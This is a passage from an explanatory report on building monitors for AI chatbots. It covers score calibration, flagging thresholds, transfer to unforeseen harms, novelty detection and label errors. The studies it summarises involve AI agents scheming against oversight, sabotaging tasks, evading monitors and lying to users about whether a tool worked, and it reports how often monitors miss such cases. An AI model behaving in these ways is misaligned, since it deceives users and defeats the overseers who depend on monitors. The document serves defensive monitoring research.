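Another use is to correct a classifier's scores. Training sets often contain far more harmful items than real traffic does, which makes the scores too high. The correction is:

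real odds = (odds from the score) × (real prevalence odds) / (training prevalence odds)

If half of the training messages were scams, the training odds are 1 and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9. At a real prevalence of 0.2%, the odds are about 9 × 0.002, or 0.018, a probability of 1.8%. This assumes that the classifier's scores were calibrated on the training mix and that scams in real traffic look like those in the training set.

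The company can also use the estimate during training, to constrain the share of positives. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026), this is called proportion matching. The training program averages the classifier's scores over a group of items and pushes the average towards the known share of positives, for example with this penalty:

penalty = (average score − expected share)²

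*On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) describes how to train a classifier on many groups of items when the share of each group that has a given label is known. If 30% of the messages from new accounts are scams but only 1% of those from old accounts are, the classifier can learn from what differs between the two groups. The paper proves that, under some conditions, a classifier that predicts the shares well will also label individual items well.

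A panel usually gives one estimate for all messages, which gives the classifier much less information. If two of 1,000 messages are scams, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a classifier that flags any one of these pairs matches the estimate exactly. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) studies this single-group case and proves that some rules that are easy to learn from labelled items are hard to learn from a proportion. One example is a rule that flags an item if it has at least one feature from an unknown list. A single estimate is therefore most useful alongside some labelled items. It can keep a classifier from flagging 5% of messages when experts expect 0.2%, but if the experts are wrong, it will push the classifier towards their mistake.

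Using the panel's estimate as a soft label for every message would not help either. If each of the 10 million messages is labelled 0.002, the classifier can reach the lowest possible loss by scoring every message 0.002. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated if the panel was right, but they would not distinguish scams from other messages.

Panels can also help decide which harms to label first. Suppose a panel expects voice-cloning scams to cost customers $3 million next year and romance scams $1 million. If the existing monitor would prevent 90% of the first loss and 20% of the second, the remaining losses are $300,000 and $800,000, so it is probably better for experts to label romance scams first. The ranking would be the same if the panel had overestimated both losses by the same factor. The MIT panel's estimates for 24 kinds of AI risk could serve a similar purpose, even though nobody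 has shown that they are calibrated.

### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold for flagging depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the company flags the item, it pays *F* when the item is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it lets the item through, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when:

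p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Forecasts help set the threshold for flagging an item because a missed item does not always lead to harm. Suppose experts estimate that one in 100 missed scam messages leads to a loss, and that the average loss is $20,000. A miss then costs $200 on average. If a false alarm costs $2, the threshold is 2 / 202, or about 1%. If only one in 1,000 missed messages leads to a loss, a miss costs $20 on average and the threshold rises to about 9%.

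The company has to compare this threshold with the corrected probability, not with the classifier's raw score. In the earlier example, a raw score of 0.9 meant a probability of 1.8%, so the monitor should flag the message. A raw score of 0.8 means a probability of 0.8%, which is below the threshold. The cut-off on the raw scale is about 0.83. But if the panel overestimated the prevalence and it is really 0.02%, the cut-off should be 0.98, and a company using 0.83 would flag many messages that are not worth the cost.

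The formula assumes that a flag prevents the harm and that a correct flag costs nothing. If reading a real scam also costs $2 of staff time, the threshold becomes F / M, which is almost the same when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. The formula also leaves out limits on staff time, so a company whose reviewers can read only 500 messages a day may have to set a higher threshold than the formula gives.

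For catastrophic harms, the threshold can become too low to use. If a missed conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, a miss costs $100,000 on average. If a false alarm costs $2, the threshold is then 0.002%. The monitor would have to distinguish a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.003%, and there are too few real cases to check whether it can. Developers may instead fix the share of ordinary conversations they are willing to block. In many of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Choosing that share still requires a judgement about costs, because a company that considered misses more serious would accept more than one flag per 1,000 conversations.

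## Whether a monitor finds harms its labels did not cover

Every method so far starts with a harm that somebody can describe. A company with a monitor for investment scams would also like it to catch the next kind of fraud, which nobody has described yet. The case for expecting this has four parts:

1. Different harms share features, such as deception or an intent to hurt someone.
2. Training on known harms teaches a monitor those features and not surface cues, such as certain words or a certain style.
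3. New harms have the same features.
4. A new harm will therefore score above the monitor's threshold.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but their results are hard to compare because "new" can mean several things.

### What "new" means in a test

| What is new | How researchers test it | Which missing records it speaks to |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | Show the monitor known harms in another language, style or type of log | Rare harms, whose few known cases may look alike |
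| Category | Remove one type of harm from training and test on it | Foreseen new harms, roughly |
| Domain or rule | Move the monitor to another field, or give it another question to answer | Foreseen new harms that already have a rubric |
| Time | Train on data up to a certain date and test on harms that people first described later | Unforeseen harms |

These kinds of newness can also occur separately. *UniGuard* (2026) points out that a monitor may have processed records of AI agents' actions before, but never in the format a particular program produces. In other cases, the format may be familiar but the rule may be one the monitor has never applied.

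Removing a category from the training data is a convenient way to imitate a new harm, but it makes the monitor's task easier than it would be in practice. The removed category already has a name, so the language model underlying the monitor was probably trained on text about it. Researchers also delete the category's examples, whereas real examples of an unforeseen harm would stay in the training set labelled "harmless", because the labellers had no category for them. Those labels would train the monitor to classify the harm as harmless, which is worse than giving it no examples.

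### Features that harms share

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence that language models produce different types of harmful reply through one shared mechanism. The researchers used one type of harmful request to choose which parts of a model to delete, then tested the model on another type, after removing any examples that belonged to both. The study treats detecting harm as a separate ability from producing it, so the result doesn't guarantee that a monitor can rely on shared features.

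*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures how a model's internal activity differs, on average, between harmful and harmless prompts in several widely used languages. A small classifier built on those differences also worked in other languages, where it was competitive with a larger one. This is encouraging for rare harms, because the next case may be the same harm in different words. The result doesn't show that a monitor would recognise a different kind of harm, such as blackmail if it had been trained on scams.

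### Surface cues

Even if harms share features, a monitor may learn something else that happens to separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of the text. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of other items from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful collections.

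To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, such as "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. They had mostly learned how people phrase the requests in those collections. A program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar items.

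More varied training data helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 sources, trained probes on all but one source and tested them on the one left out. For one model, AUC (the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one) was 0.996 when the training and test items came from the same sources and 0.912 when the source was new. Most sources were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the right answer just by identifying the source.

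Fomin also measured how much each feature in a probe depended on a single source:

retention = weight without the source / weight with all sources

If a feature's weight drops from 1 to 0.3 when one source is missing, its retention is 0.3. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its lowest retention was below 0.5. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts. Fomin tried seven corrections, such as giving small sources more weight, and none raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points.

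The choice of training data can still make a large difference. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested small classifiers on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A classifier trained on one data set wrongly flagged 40% of these prompts. One with the same design, trained on the WildGuardMix data set, flagged 5.6%.

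*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also used WildGuardMix and found that its probes worked relatively well on three other collections, though they raised many false alarms. The study attributes these mainly to different definitions of harm. A monitor can therefore score poorly on a new collection because it has learned surface cues, or only because the new collection defines harm differently.

### Leaving a category out

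*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* also directly tests new categories by comparing a classifier trained on all 16 WildGuardMix topics with one trained without four of them, chosen at random.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
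| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Performance barely fell on three of the four topics. But the training data still included a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm, which is very close to disinformation. Copyright probably had no closely related topic in the training data, and a request to reproduce a song's lyrics looks much like any other request for text.

The F1 scores also make the drop for copyright look smaller than it is. If all the test prompts on a topic were harmful, no flag could be wrong, so precision would be 100% and:

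F1 = 2 × sensitivity / (1 + sensitivity)

An F1 of 87.3% then means the classifier caught 77% of the copyright violations, and an F1 of 62.2% means it caught 45%.

Fomin's data shows the same dependence on similar training examples. Two of the sources consisted of plain harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when it trained on one and judged the other, but fell to 44.6% when Fomin removed both from the training data. Fomin attributes the drop to the close resemblance between the two sources. Accuracy on two other categories fell by a point or less, perhaps because the sources within them were less alike.

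Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, held out harms that differ more from the training data. Existing monitors were trained on so much material that it is hard to find a failure it doesn't include. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme sycophancy, scheming against oversight, insecure code and lying to users about whether a software tool had worked. A language model checked samples of the training data for stray examples. It flagged very few, and most of those were flagged by mistake.

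The monitors caught an average of 39% of the failures when the threshold was set so that they seldom flagged familiar, safe conversations. That is well short of reliable, but still useful for harms with no training examples. Researchers had already described all seven failures, so the result is weaker evidence about harms nobody has thought of.

### From cyber harm to misbehaving agents

A company can also train a monitor on one question and later ask it another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, studied this with Qwen3, a family of open language models. They put a question and a text in the prompt, had the model answer 1 or 0, and trained it only on that one-character answer. They used four training tasks:

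- 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack or similar harm
- 50,000 synthetic conversations about chemical weapons, labelled in the same way
- transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks, labelled by whether the agent also did something dangerous that nobody had asked for
- 25,000 film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, as a deliberately unrelated task

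Language models wrote the cyber conversations from a written policy, and a stronger model checked the labels. The main test was to detect whether an agent had pursued a side task, sabotaged something or evaded oversight. It used agent transcripts from two software environments that were not in the training data.

Martin and Roger compared the gain from each task with the gain from training on agent transcripts:

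share recovered = (AUC after other training − AUC before) / (AUC after training on agents − AUC before)

Cyber training recovered 75% of the AUC gain from training on agents. For example, if training on agents had raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, cyber training would have raised it to 0.89. The other tasks transferred less well, which suggests that similarity between tasks matters. A user planning a cyberattack and an agent sabotaging its task may both use a computer system without permission and hide what they are doing.

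Some of the gain may be unrelated to harm. In another test, the models had to spot an AI that was secretly solving a maths problem while it answered a biology question. The model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's poor calibration on this test. Training on almost any yes-or-no question might correct some of that.

A company with a few examples of the new harm can combine them with examples of a related one. Adding cyber conversations to the agent transcripts kept improving the results, even when there were 14 times as many conversations as transcripts. This helps with rare harms because cyber conversations are easy to generate, while real cases of dangerous agents are scarce.

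The benefits also extended beyond one-character answers. After cyber training, the smallest model's AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering. When asked to summarise transcripts, the model mentioned dangerous actions no more often than before, but described them as suspicious more often. Rewording the question or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 made no difference.

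Martin and Roger also tried to do without human labels. They had the model label the data after reasoning, trained it to give the same answers without reasoning, and repeated this five times. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained on the true labels. This works only if the model can already recognise the harm when it reasons first, so experts are still needed for harms that it misjudges even after reasoning.

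These results are less conclusive about whether a monitor would flag a new harm. AUC measures whether harmful items tend to rank above harmless ones. A monitor can have an AUC of 0.94 and still miss most cases if its threshold allows only one false alarm in 1,000. The prompt also told the models what misbehaviour to look for, so the test covers only new harms that someone has foreseen. Martin and Roger add that they studied only a few tasks and mostly one family of models.

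### When the question changes

Martin and Roger found two ways in which training on one task made their models worse at following instructions. In what they call "overflowing", a model trained to answer whether something was a cyberattack also answered "yes" to chemical harms and misinformation. In what they call "sticking", a trained model was shown familiar kinds of harmful conversation and asked whether the user was French. It often answered as if the question were about harm, although it could answer correctly before training.

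*LPG* (2026) describes something similar in a specialised monitor called DynaGuard. The researchers took items that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. A small general-purpose model changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard, which is larger and built to judge items against policies, did so only 36% of the time. A company that updates its rubric therefore can't assume its monitor will apply the changes.

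Martin and Roger's remedy is to add ordinary instruction-following training. How this is done matters because each classification example contributes a single token, or unit of text, while an ordinary reply has thousands. Their experiment used 3,000 classification answers and about 800 million tokens of ordinary replies. Mixing the two weakened the effect of the classification training. Doing all the classification training first preserved most of its benefit and largely corrected both failures. Giving the classification answers more weight also helped preserve the benefit.

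Overflowing could help with unforeseen harms, because a monitor for cyberattacks that also flags other harmful conversations might catch something nobody thought to ask about. But nobody can control what else it will flag, and a company can't tell users what the rule is. It is probably safer to correct the overflowing and get the same benefit by asking a broad question, such as whether the AI did anything dangerous, alongside the narrow ones.

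### Harms that look like ordinary business

Cyberattacks and sabotage by agents are fairly similar, but *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on harms less like their training data. The researchers, most of whom work at the financial information company Bloomberg, listed the risks that financial firms face under their industry's rules, such as disclosing confidential information, giving improper investment advice and helping with market abuse.

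Over four exercises, people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI produced 10,400 inputs while trying to make financial question-answering systems break these rules. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the inputs, and the majority label was used. In total, 5,898 inputs counted as unsafe. Gehrmann and colleagues ran four general-purpose monitors on the inputs, first with their standard instructions and then with ones that described the financial risks. The researchers also wrote 649 ordinary business questions to measure false alarms.

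| Monitor | Unsafe inputs caught, standard instructions | Unsafe inputs caught, expanded instructions | False alarms on ordinary questions, expanded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

Describing the new risks barely helped three of the four monitors. The fourth caught more, but it also flagged a third of ordinary questions. When the monitors checked the systems' replies instead of the users' inputs, none caught more than 25% of the unsafe replies.

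Much of this failure comes from rules that are unfamiliar to the monitor. "Should I buy SPY today?" asks about a fund that tracks the US stock market. The question contains no deception or ill will, and it would usually be harmless on a general chatbot. It is a risk here because the firm's system may not be allowed to recommend investments. Learning everything that fraud, violence and hate speech have in common would not teach a monitor to flag it.

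The monitors also did badly on familiar harms. One category in the study covered violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects that could cause embarrassing headlines. Llama Guard 3's F1 score was 0.94 on its developers' own test but 0.34 on this category. ShieldGemma's score fell from 0.83 to 0.55, and AEGIS's from 0.76 to 0.58. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that definitions differ somewhat, but after reading examples they conclude that this doesn't explain most of the drop.

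The study also counted off-topic questions as violations, which makes general monitors look worse in the overall figures. All four are fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, and the study did not include a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy it is given. Newer models may follow the financial rules better, but somebody would still need to write those rules down.

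Coverage is also uneven outside finance. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested monitors against the rules of several industries and platforms. On Instagram's rules, the monitors' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

### Tests on later data

The closest way to simulate an unforeseen harm would be to freeze a monitor, wait until people discover a new harm, and then test the monitor on it. A company could, for instance, run a monitor from 2022 on transcripts of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Such tests are rare, partly because most collections of harmful prompts have no dates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) presents a dated collection of about 23,500 prompts from February to December 2023, but it covers attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, not new kinds of harm.

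In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 language models detect hate speech in Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older associations. For example, "gammon" used to mean only ham but has become a political insult in Britain.

However, most of that fall may have occurred because hateful posts were scarcer in the 2022 sample than in the 2017 sample. One of the 20 models correctly identified no hateful posts in any year. If it called every post harmless, its other scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 sample. When harmful items become scarcer, false alarms make up a larger share of a monitor's flags, so F1 falls even if the monitor is no worse. With the same sensitivity and false-positive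 rate in both years, GPT-4o's F1 would still have dropped to about 0.64. GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, after all the posts were written.

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids the problem of changing samples by testing models on 341 pairs of sentences. The only difference within each pair is that the second sentence replaces one word with a newly coined synonym. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. New vocabulary can therefore affect detection even when the meaning stays the same.

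Computer security has better tests of how detectors perform over time. *McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors on Android malware from 2013 and found that their F1 scores fell sharply on later samples, up to 2025. The decline was uneven, but the scores never came close to their original level again. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of web addresses that malicious software generates automatically. Detectors trained on data from 2023 started well but got much worse within a year or two, so retraining them every year helped only briefly. These detectors may become outdated faster than a monitor for delusions or bad medical advice, because criminals have a reason to keep changing their software.

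### Looking for the unusual

A monitor that can't recognise a new harm might still flag an item as unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection, and it needs no examples of the new harm.

One method measures how far an item is from the average training item. Suppose the company describes each message by two numbers, its length and how often it mentions money. If these vary independently:

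distance² = ((length − average length) / usual spread)² + ((mentions − average mentions) / usual spread)²

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. Suppose messages average 60 words with a spread of 20, and average one mention of money with a spread of 0.5. A message of 80 words with four mentions then has a squared distance of 1² + 6² = 37, or a distance of about 6.1. This is very unusual, almost entirely because of the mentions of money. The full version, called Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for features that vary together. In practice, the features are hundreds or thousands of numbers from inside a language model.

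Another method uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of each word))

If the model gives each word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Strange phrasing or an odd sequence of events raises it.

Feng and colleagues added both methods to their monitors. Average sensitivity to the seven missing failures rose from 39% to 45%, so the combined system still missed more than half of them, but the gain was bigger than they got from a monitor 20 times larger. In their example, a software tool fails and a chatbot tells the user that it worked. The ordinary monitor classifies the conversation as safe because tools had always worked in the training data, while the novelty detector flags the unfamiliar error.

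In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, then had it flag whatever looked different from them. When they set it to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one well-known collection, it wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, compared with 75% for the best existing system they tried.

That comparison may overstate how well the method works, because the harmful items came from collections of offensive posts and the safe ones from collections of instructions to chatbots. A detector could separate the two by distinguishing tweets from instructions, the same shortcut that Fomin found in probes. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer needless refusals than traditional methods on prompts that merely look harmful, which is better evidence. But the method still relies on the assumption that harmful prompts are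 unusual and safe ones are not.

Both halves of that assumption can fail. Feng and colleagues include 500 harmless conversations in Swahili in their tests, because a monitor trained on English should rate them as unusual. A new medical term, a news event or a popular game can also produce thousands of unusual but harmless messages overnight.

The reverse case, in which harmful messages look ordinary, is more dangerous. A romance scammer may send weeks of friendly messages before asking for money, and any one of them could come from a real partner. When a chatbot encourages someone's delusions, each reply may be warm, fluent and much like millions of others. The harm comes from the user's condition and from repetition, which a detector that reads single messages can't measure. "Should I buy SPY today?" would not look unusual either, because people often ask chatbots such questions.

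### Sending unusual items to experts

Because novelty is such a weak sign of harm, it makes more sense to use it to choose what experts read than to block items automatically. A company could combine the two in this way:

1. The monitor and a novelty detector both score every conversation.
2. Software groups the most unusual conversations by similarity.
3. Experts read a few from each group, without a checklist, and write down what concerns them.
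4. If a group is harmless, its conversations go into the training data with that label, so that the detector stops flagging similar ones.
5. If a group is harmful, the experts define a new category, write a rubric and label more examples.
6. The company retrains the monitor and runs it on stored conversations to look for earlier cases.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, the detector flags the most unusual 0.1% for experts, and a new harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, or ten a day. If the detector flags half of those ten, five of the 1,000 conversations the experts receive each day will contain the harm. That is one in 200, or 500 times the normal rate. Grouping similar conversations should make the cases easier to notice, because five together stand out more than five scattered ones. But if the new harm looks ordinary, the detector will flag it no more often than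 anything else, and the experts will receive one case every 100 days on average.

Published evidence covers only parts of this process. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that people review and label flagged items to improve monitors over time, but they don't measure the results. Feng and colleagues suggest returning harmless anomalies to the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a monitor with the items that its novelty detector finds. The detector correctly identified at least 992 of 1,050 unfamiliar attack prompts, and the researchers used those 992 to test the updating. Because all 992 were attacks, no expert had to separate harmful items from harmless ones, which would be most of the experts' work in practice. None of these studies reports how many expert hours it takes to find one new harm, or how long it takes to get from the first case to a working label.

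Language models could do some of the sorting, but they tend to put new harms into old categories. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories at random from a list and tested whether models could tell if a harmful item fitted any that remained. GPT-4o mini scored between 32% and 57% on F1, depending on the test set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 15% and 43%. The researchers' own model, also called ProGuard and trained for this task, scored 57% to 68%. Even that is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "none of these" would score 67% if half of the items belonged to the missing categories.

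A monitor that assigns a new harm to an existing category may still block it. But the experts will see only another case of, say, fraud, and have no reason to write a new rubric. It therefore helps if they read some of the items the monitor flagged with confidence, as well as the unusual ones.

When new harms look ordinary, experts would take too long to find them by reading random conversations. Complaints from users, reports from doctors and fraud victims' bank records are more practical sources, because experts can start from the damage and trace it back to the conversation.

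## How label errors spread into training, tests and reported harm rates

However a company collects expert labels, some will be wrong. For a rare harm, even a small error rate can make most "harmful" labels wrong. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, and in 100 of them a user is getting help with an investment scam. A panel of experts labels them all, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

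| | Scams | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel labels it harmful | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Panel labels it harmless | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 "harmful" labels are right, or 8%. The panel is wrong about just one harmless conversation in 100, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every scam. The share of "harmful" labels that are right is the panel's precision:

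precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

For half of these labels to be right, the panel would have to lower its false-positive rate to 0.09%, or one mistake in about 1,100 harmless conversations.

Suppose the company gives the same panel 100,000 synthetic conversations, 20% of them scams. The panel catches 18,000 of the 20,000 scams and wrongly flags 800 of the 80,000 harmless conversations, so about 96% of its "harmful" labels are right. That share is higher than on real traffic only because the company chose a mix with more scams. Eleven of every twelve flags would still be wrong if the company used the panel, or a monitor that copied it, on real traffic. The 96% also leaves out the 2,000 scams that the panel labelled harmless. Invented scams may be easier to recognise than real ones, in which case the panel's error rates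 would be higher on real traffic.

Trained monitors have the same problem. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open language models answer about 6,000 prompts and an AI judge label the replies. About 3.6% of the test replies were harmful. Their best monitor, a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on these labels, caught 88% of the harmful replies, and 75% of its flags were right. That implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, so this monitor is roughly as accurate as the panel in the example. With the same error rates, 95% of its flags would be right if a fifth of the replies were harmful, but only about 7% if one in 1,000 were.

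### Random errors in training

The effect of wrong labels on a monitor depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a training set is half scams and half honest messages, and 60% of the scams promise guaranteed returns but only 20% of the honest messages do. A monitor can learn from this gap of 40 percentage points. If tired labellers flip one label in five at random, the messages labelled "scam" are 80% scams and 20% honest, and 52% of them contain the promise. Among the messages labelled "honest", 28% do. The gap keeps its direction but shrinks to 24 points, which is the original gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the error rate.

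A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the company can make up for the errors with more data:

labels needed, compared with a set without errors = 1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |

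The theory broadly supports this factor. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) show in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* that, in the worst case, a label error rate of e raises the guaranteed upper limit on a classifier's error by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), and restoring that limit takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. They also prove that some loss is unavoidable whatever the training method, but this proof gives only the smaller factor, 1 / (1 − 2e). At an error rate of 20%, the worst case therefore requires somewhere between 1.7 and 2.8 times as many labels.

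Random errors do much more damage when the harm is rare. Only 8% of the 1,089 conversations the panel labelled "harmful" are scams, so any difference between scams and harmless conversations shrinks to about 8% of its true size. By the same reasoning as before, these 1,089 labels are about as informative as seven correct ones (1,089 × 0.0825² = 7.4), although they include 90 real scams. Having a senior expert reread the 1,089 conversations and remove the false alarms would help the company as much as having the panel label about 1.1 million more conversations.

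Random errors do not change which conversations look most suspicious. If a conversation with certain features has a probability *p* of being a scam, the chance that the panel labels it harmful is:

0.9 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.89 × p

This rises steadily with *p*, so a monitor that learns to predict the panel's labels will rank conversations in the right order, but on a different scale. A conversation that is 50% likely to be a scam gets a score of 0.455, and one that is certain to be a scam gets 0.9. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that such errors move only the threshold for the best decision. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point for gamma-ray astronomy, where finding the threshold is the only remaining difficulty.

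In practice, label errors also make classifiers somewhat worse. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, deliberately flipped labels in a public collection of emails used to study spam filters. A classifier trained on the correct labels had an AUC of 0.975. The AUC fell to 0.970 when they flipped 10% of the labels in one class and 20% in the other, and to 0.951 when they flipped 20% and 40%. Neither class was rare, so this is a much easier case than the panel's scams.

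*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking is also preserved under a broad range of errors that are not completely random but depend on the item. For example, the order can stay the same even when graders make more mistakes on borderline messages than on obvious ones.

### Systematic errors in training

Suppose instead that all 999 of the panel's false alarms are conversations in which honest people ask about cryptocurrency. The counts in the first table stay the same, and so do the panel's sensitivity and false-positive rate. But the monitor trained on these labels learns to classify such questions as harmful. More labels from this panel would reinforce the error, and hiring more graders with the same habit wouldn't help, because shared errors don't cancel out.

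The effect of the ten missed scams also depends on why the panel missed them. If it missed them at random, they resemble the 90 it caught, and the monitor will probably still give them high scores. If all ten are scams of a new kind that no panellist recognised, the monitor learns to treat the new kind as harmless.

Whether an error has a pattern also depends on the monitor's inputs. If a grader becomes stricter late in the day, the errors are systematic for anyone who knows the time, but effectively random for a monitor that is given only the text. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out this effect for simple linear models. A student (a model trained on labels from people or other models) learns the errors it can represent and can filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but a student trained on one set has an error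 of 3, and a student trained on the other has an error of 6. A company therefore can't choose its graders by accuracy alone.

Li and Cai also show that nobody can tell the good case from the bad one by comparing supervisors with each other, because disagreement reveals only how their errors differ, not what those errors have in common. They construct two situations with identical unlabelled data and supervisors' answers but opposite best weightings of the supervisors, so telling the two apart requires some correct labels.

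A label can also be systematically wrong because it describes something other than what it is used to measure. Many public collections label prompts as malicious or harmless, but a prompt's label is a poor guide to whether the reply is harmful. Mishra and colleagues found that the prompt's label matched their judge's verdict on the reply in only 50% of cases, with a kappa of 0.06. At least 93% of the replies to "malicious" prompts were safe. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful reply, only 18 did so with all seven models. Part of the mismatch is because two of the four collections used "malicious" to mean prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions past a model, rather than a request for something harmful. A monitor trained on the prompt labels would learn to block requests that the chatbot would refuse anyway.

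Synthetic data can turn a random mistake into a systematic one. If experts label 50 conversations and software makes 200 variations of each, one mislabelled conversation produces 200 more with the same wrong label. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained a program to predict how simulated experts would label large sets of images, based on a small number of each expert's earlier answers. About 50 answers per expert were enough to close most of the gap to a system trained on the experts' full labels, but the researchers warn that errors in such a small starting set can do disproportionate damage. When labels are this scarce, it makes sense to have several experts check each one before software uses it to generate more.

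### Correcting for known error rates

A company that knows its panel's error rates can allow for random errors during training. The method of Natarajan and colleagues changes the loss that training tries to reduce. Let *H* be the monitor's usual loss on a conversation if the label is "harmful", and *S* its loss if the label is "harmless". If the panel misses a share *m* of the scams and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless conversations, the training program uses these losses instead:

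- label "harmful": ((1 − f) × H − m × S) / (1 − m − f)
- label "harmless": ((1 − m) × S − f × H) / (1 − m − f)

For the panel in the example, *m* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.01. Consider a harmless conversation, which the panel labels "harmful" 1% of the time and "harmless" 99% of the time. Its average corrected loss is:

(0.01 × (0.99H − 0.1S) + 0.99 × (0.9S − 0.01H)) / 0.89 = S

The two *H* terms cancel, which leaves the loss for the correct label. The same happens for a scam, where the average is *H*. Over many conversations, the monitor's average penalty is therefore the same as it would be with perfect labels. In one experiment with artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues reached more than 88% accuracy even though 40% of the training labels were wrong.

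The correction doesn't restore the information that the errors destroyed, so the company still needs more data. It also assumes that every harmless conversation has the same chance of a wrong label, so it can't remove systematic errors, and honest questions about cryptocurrency would still get high scores.

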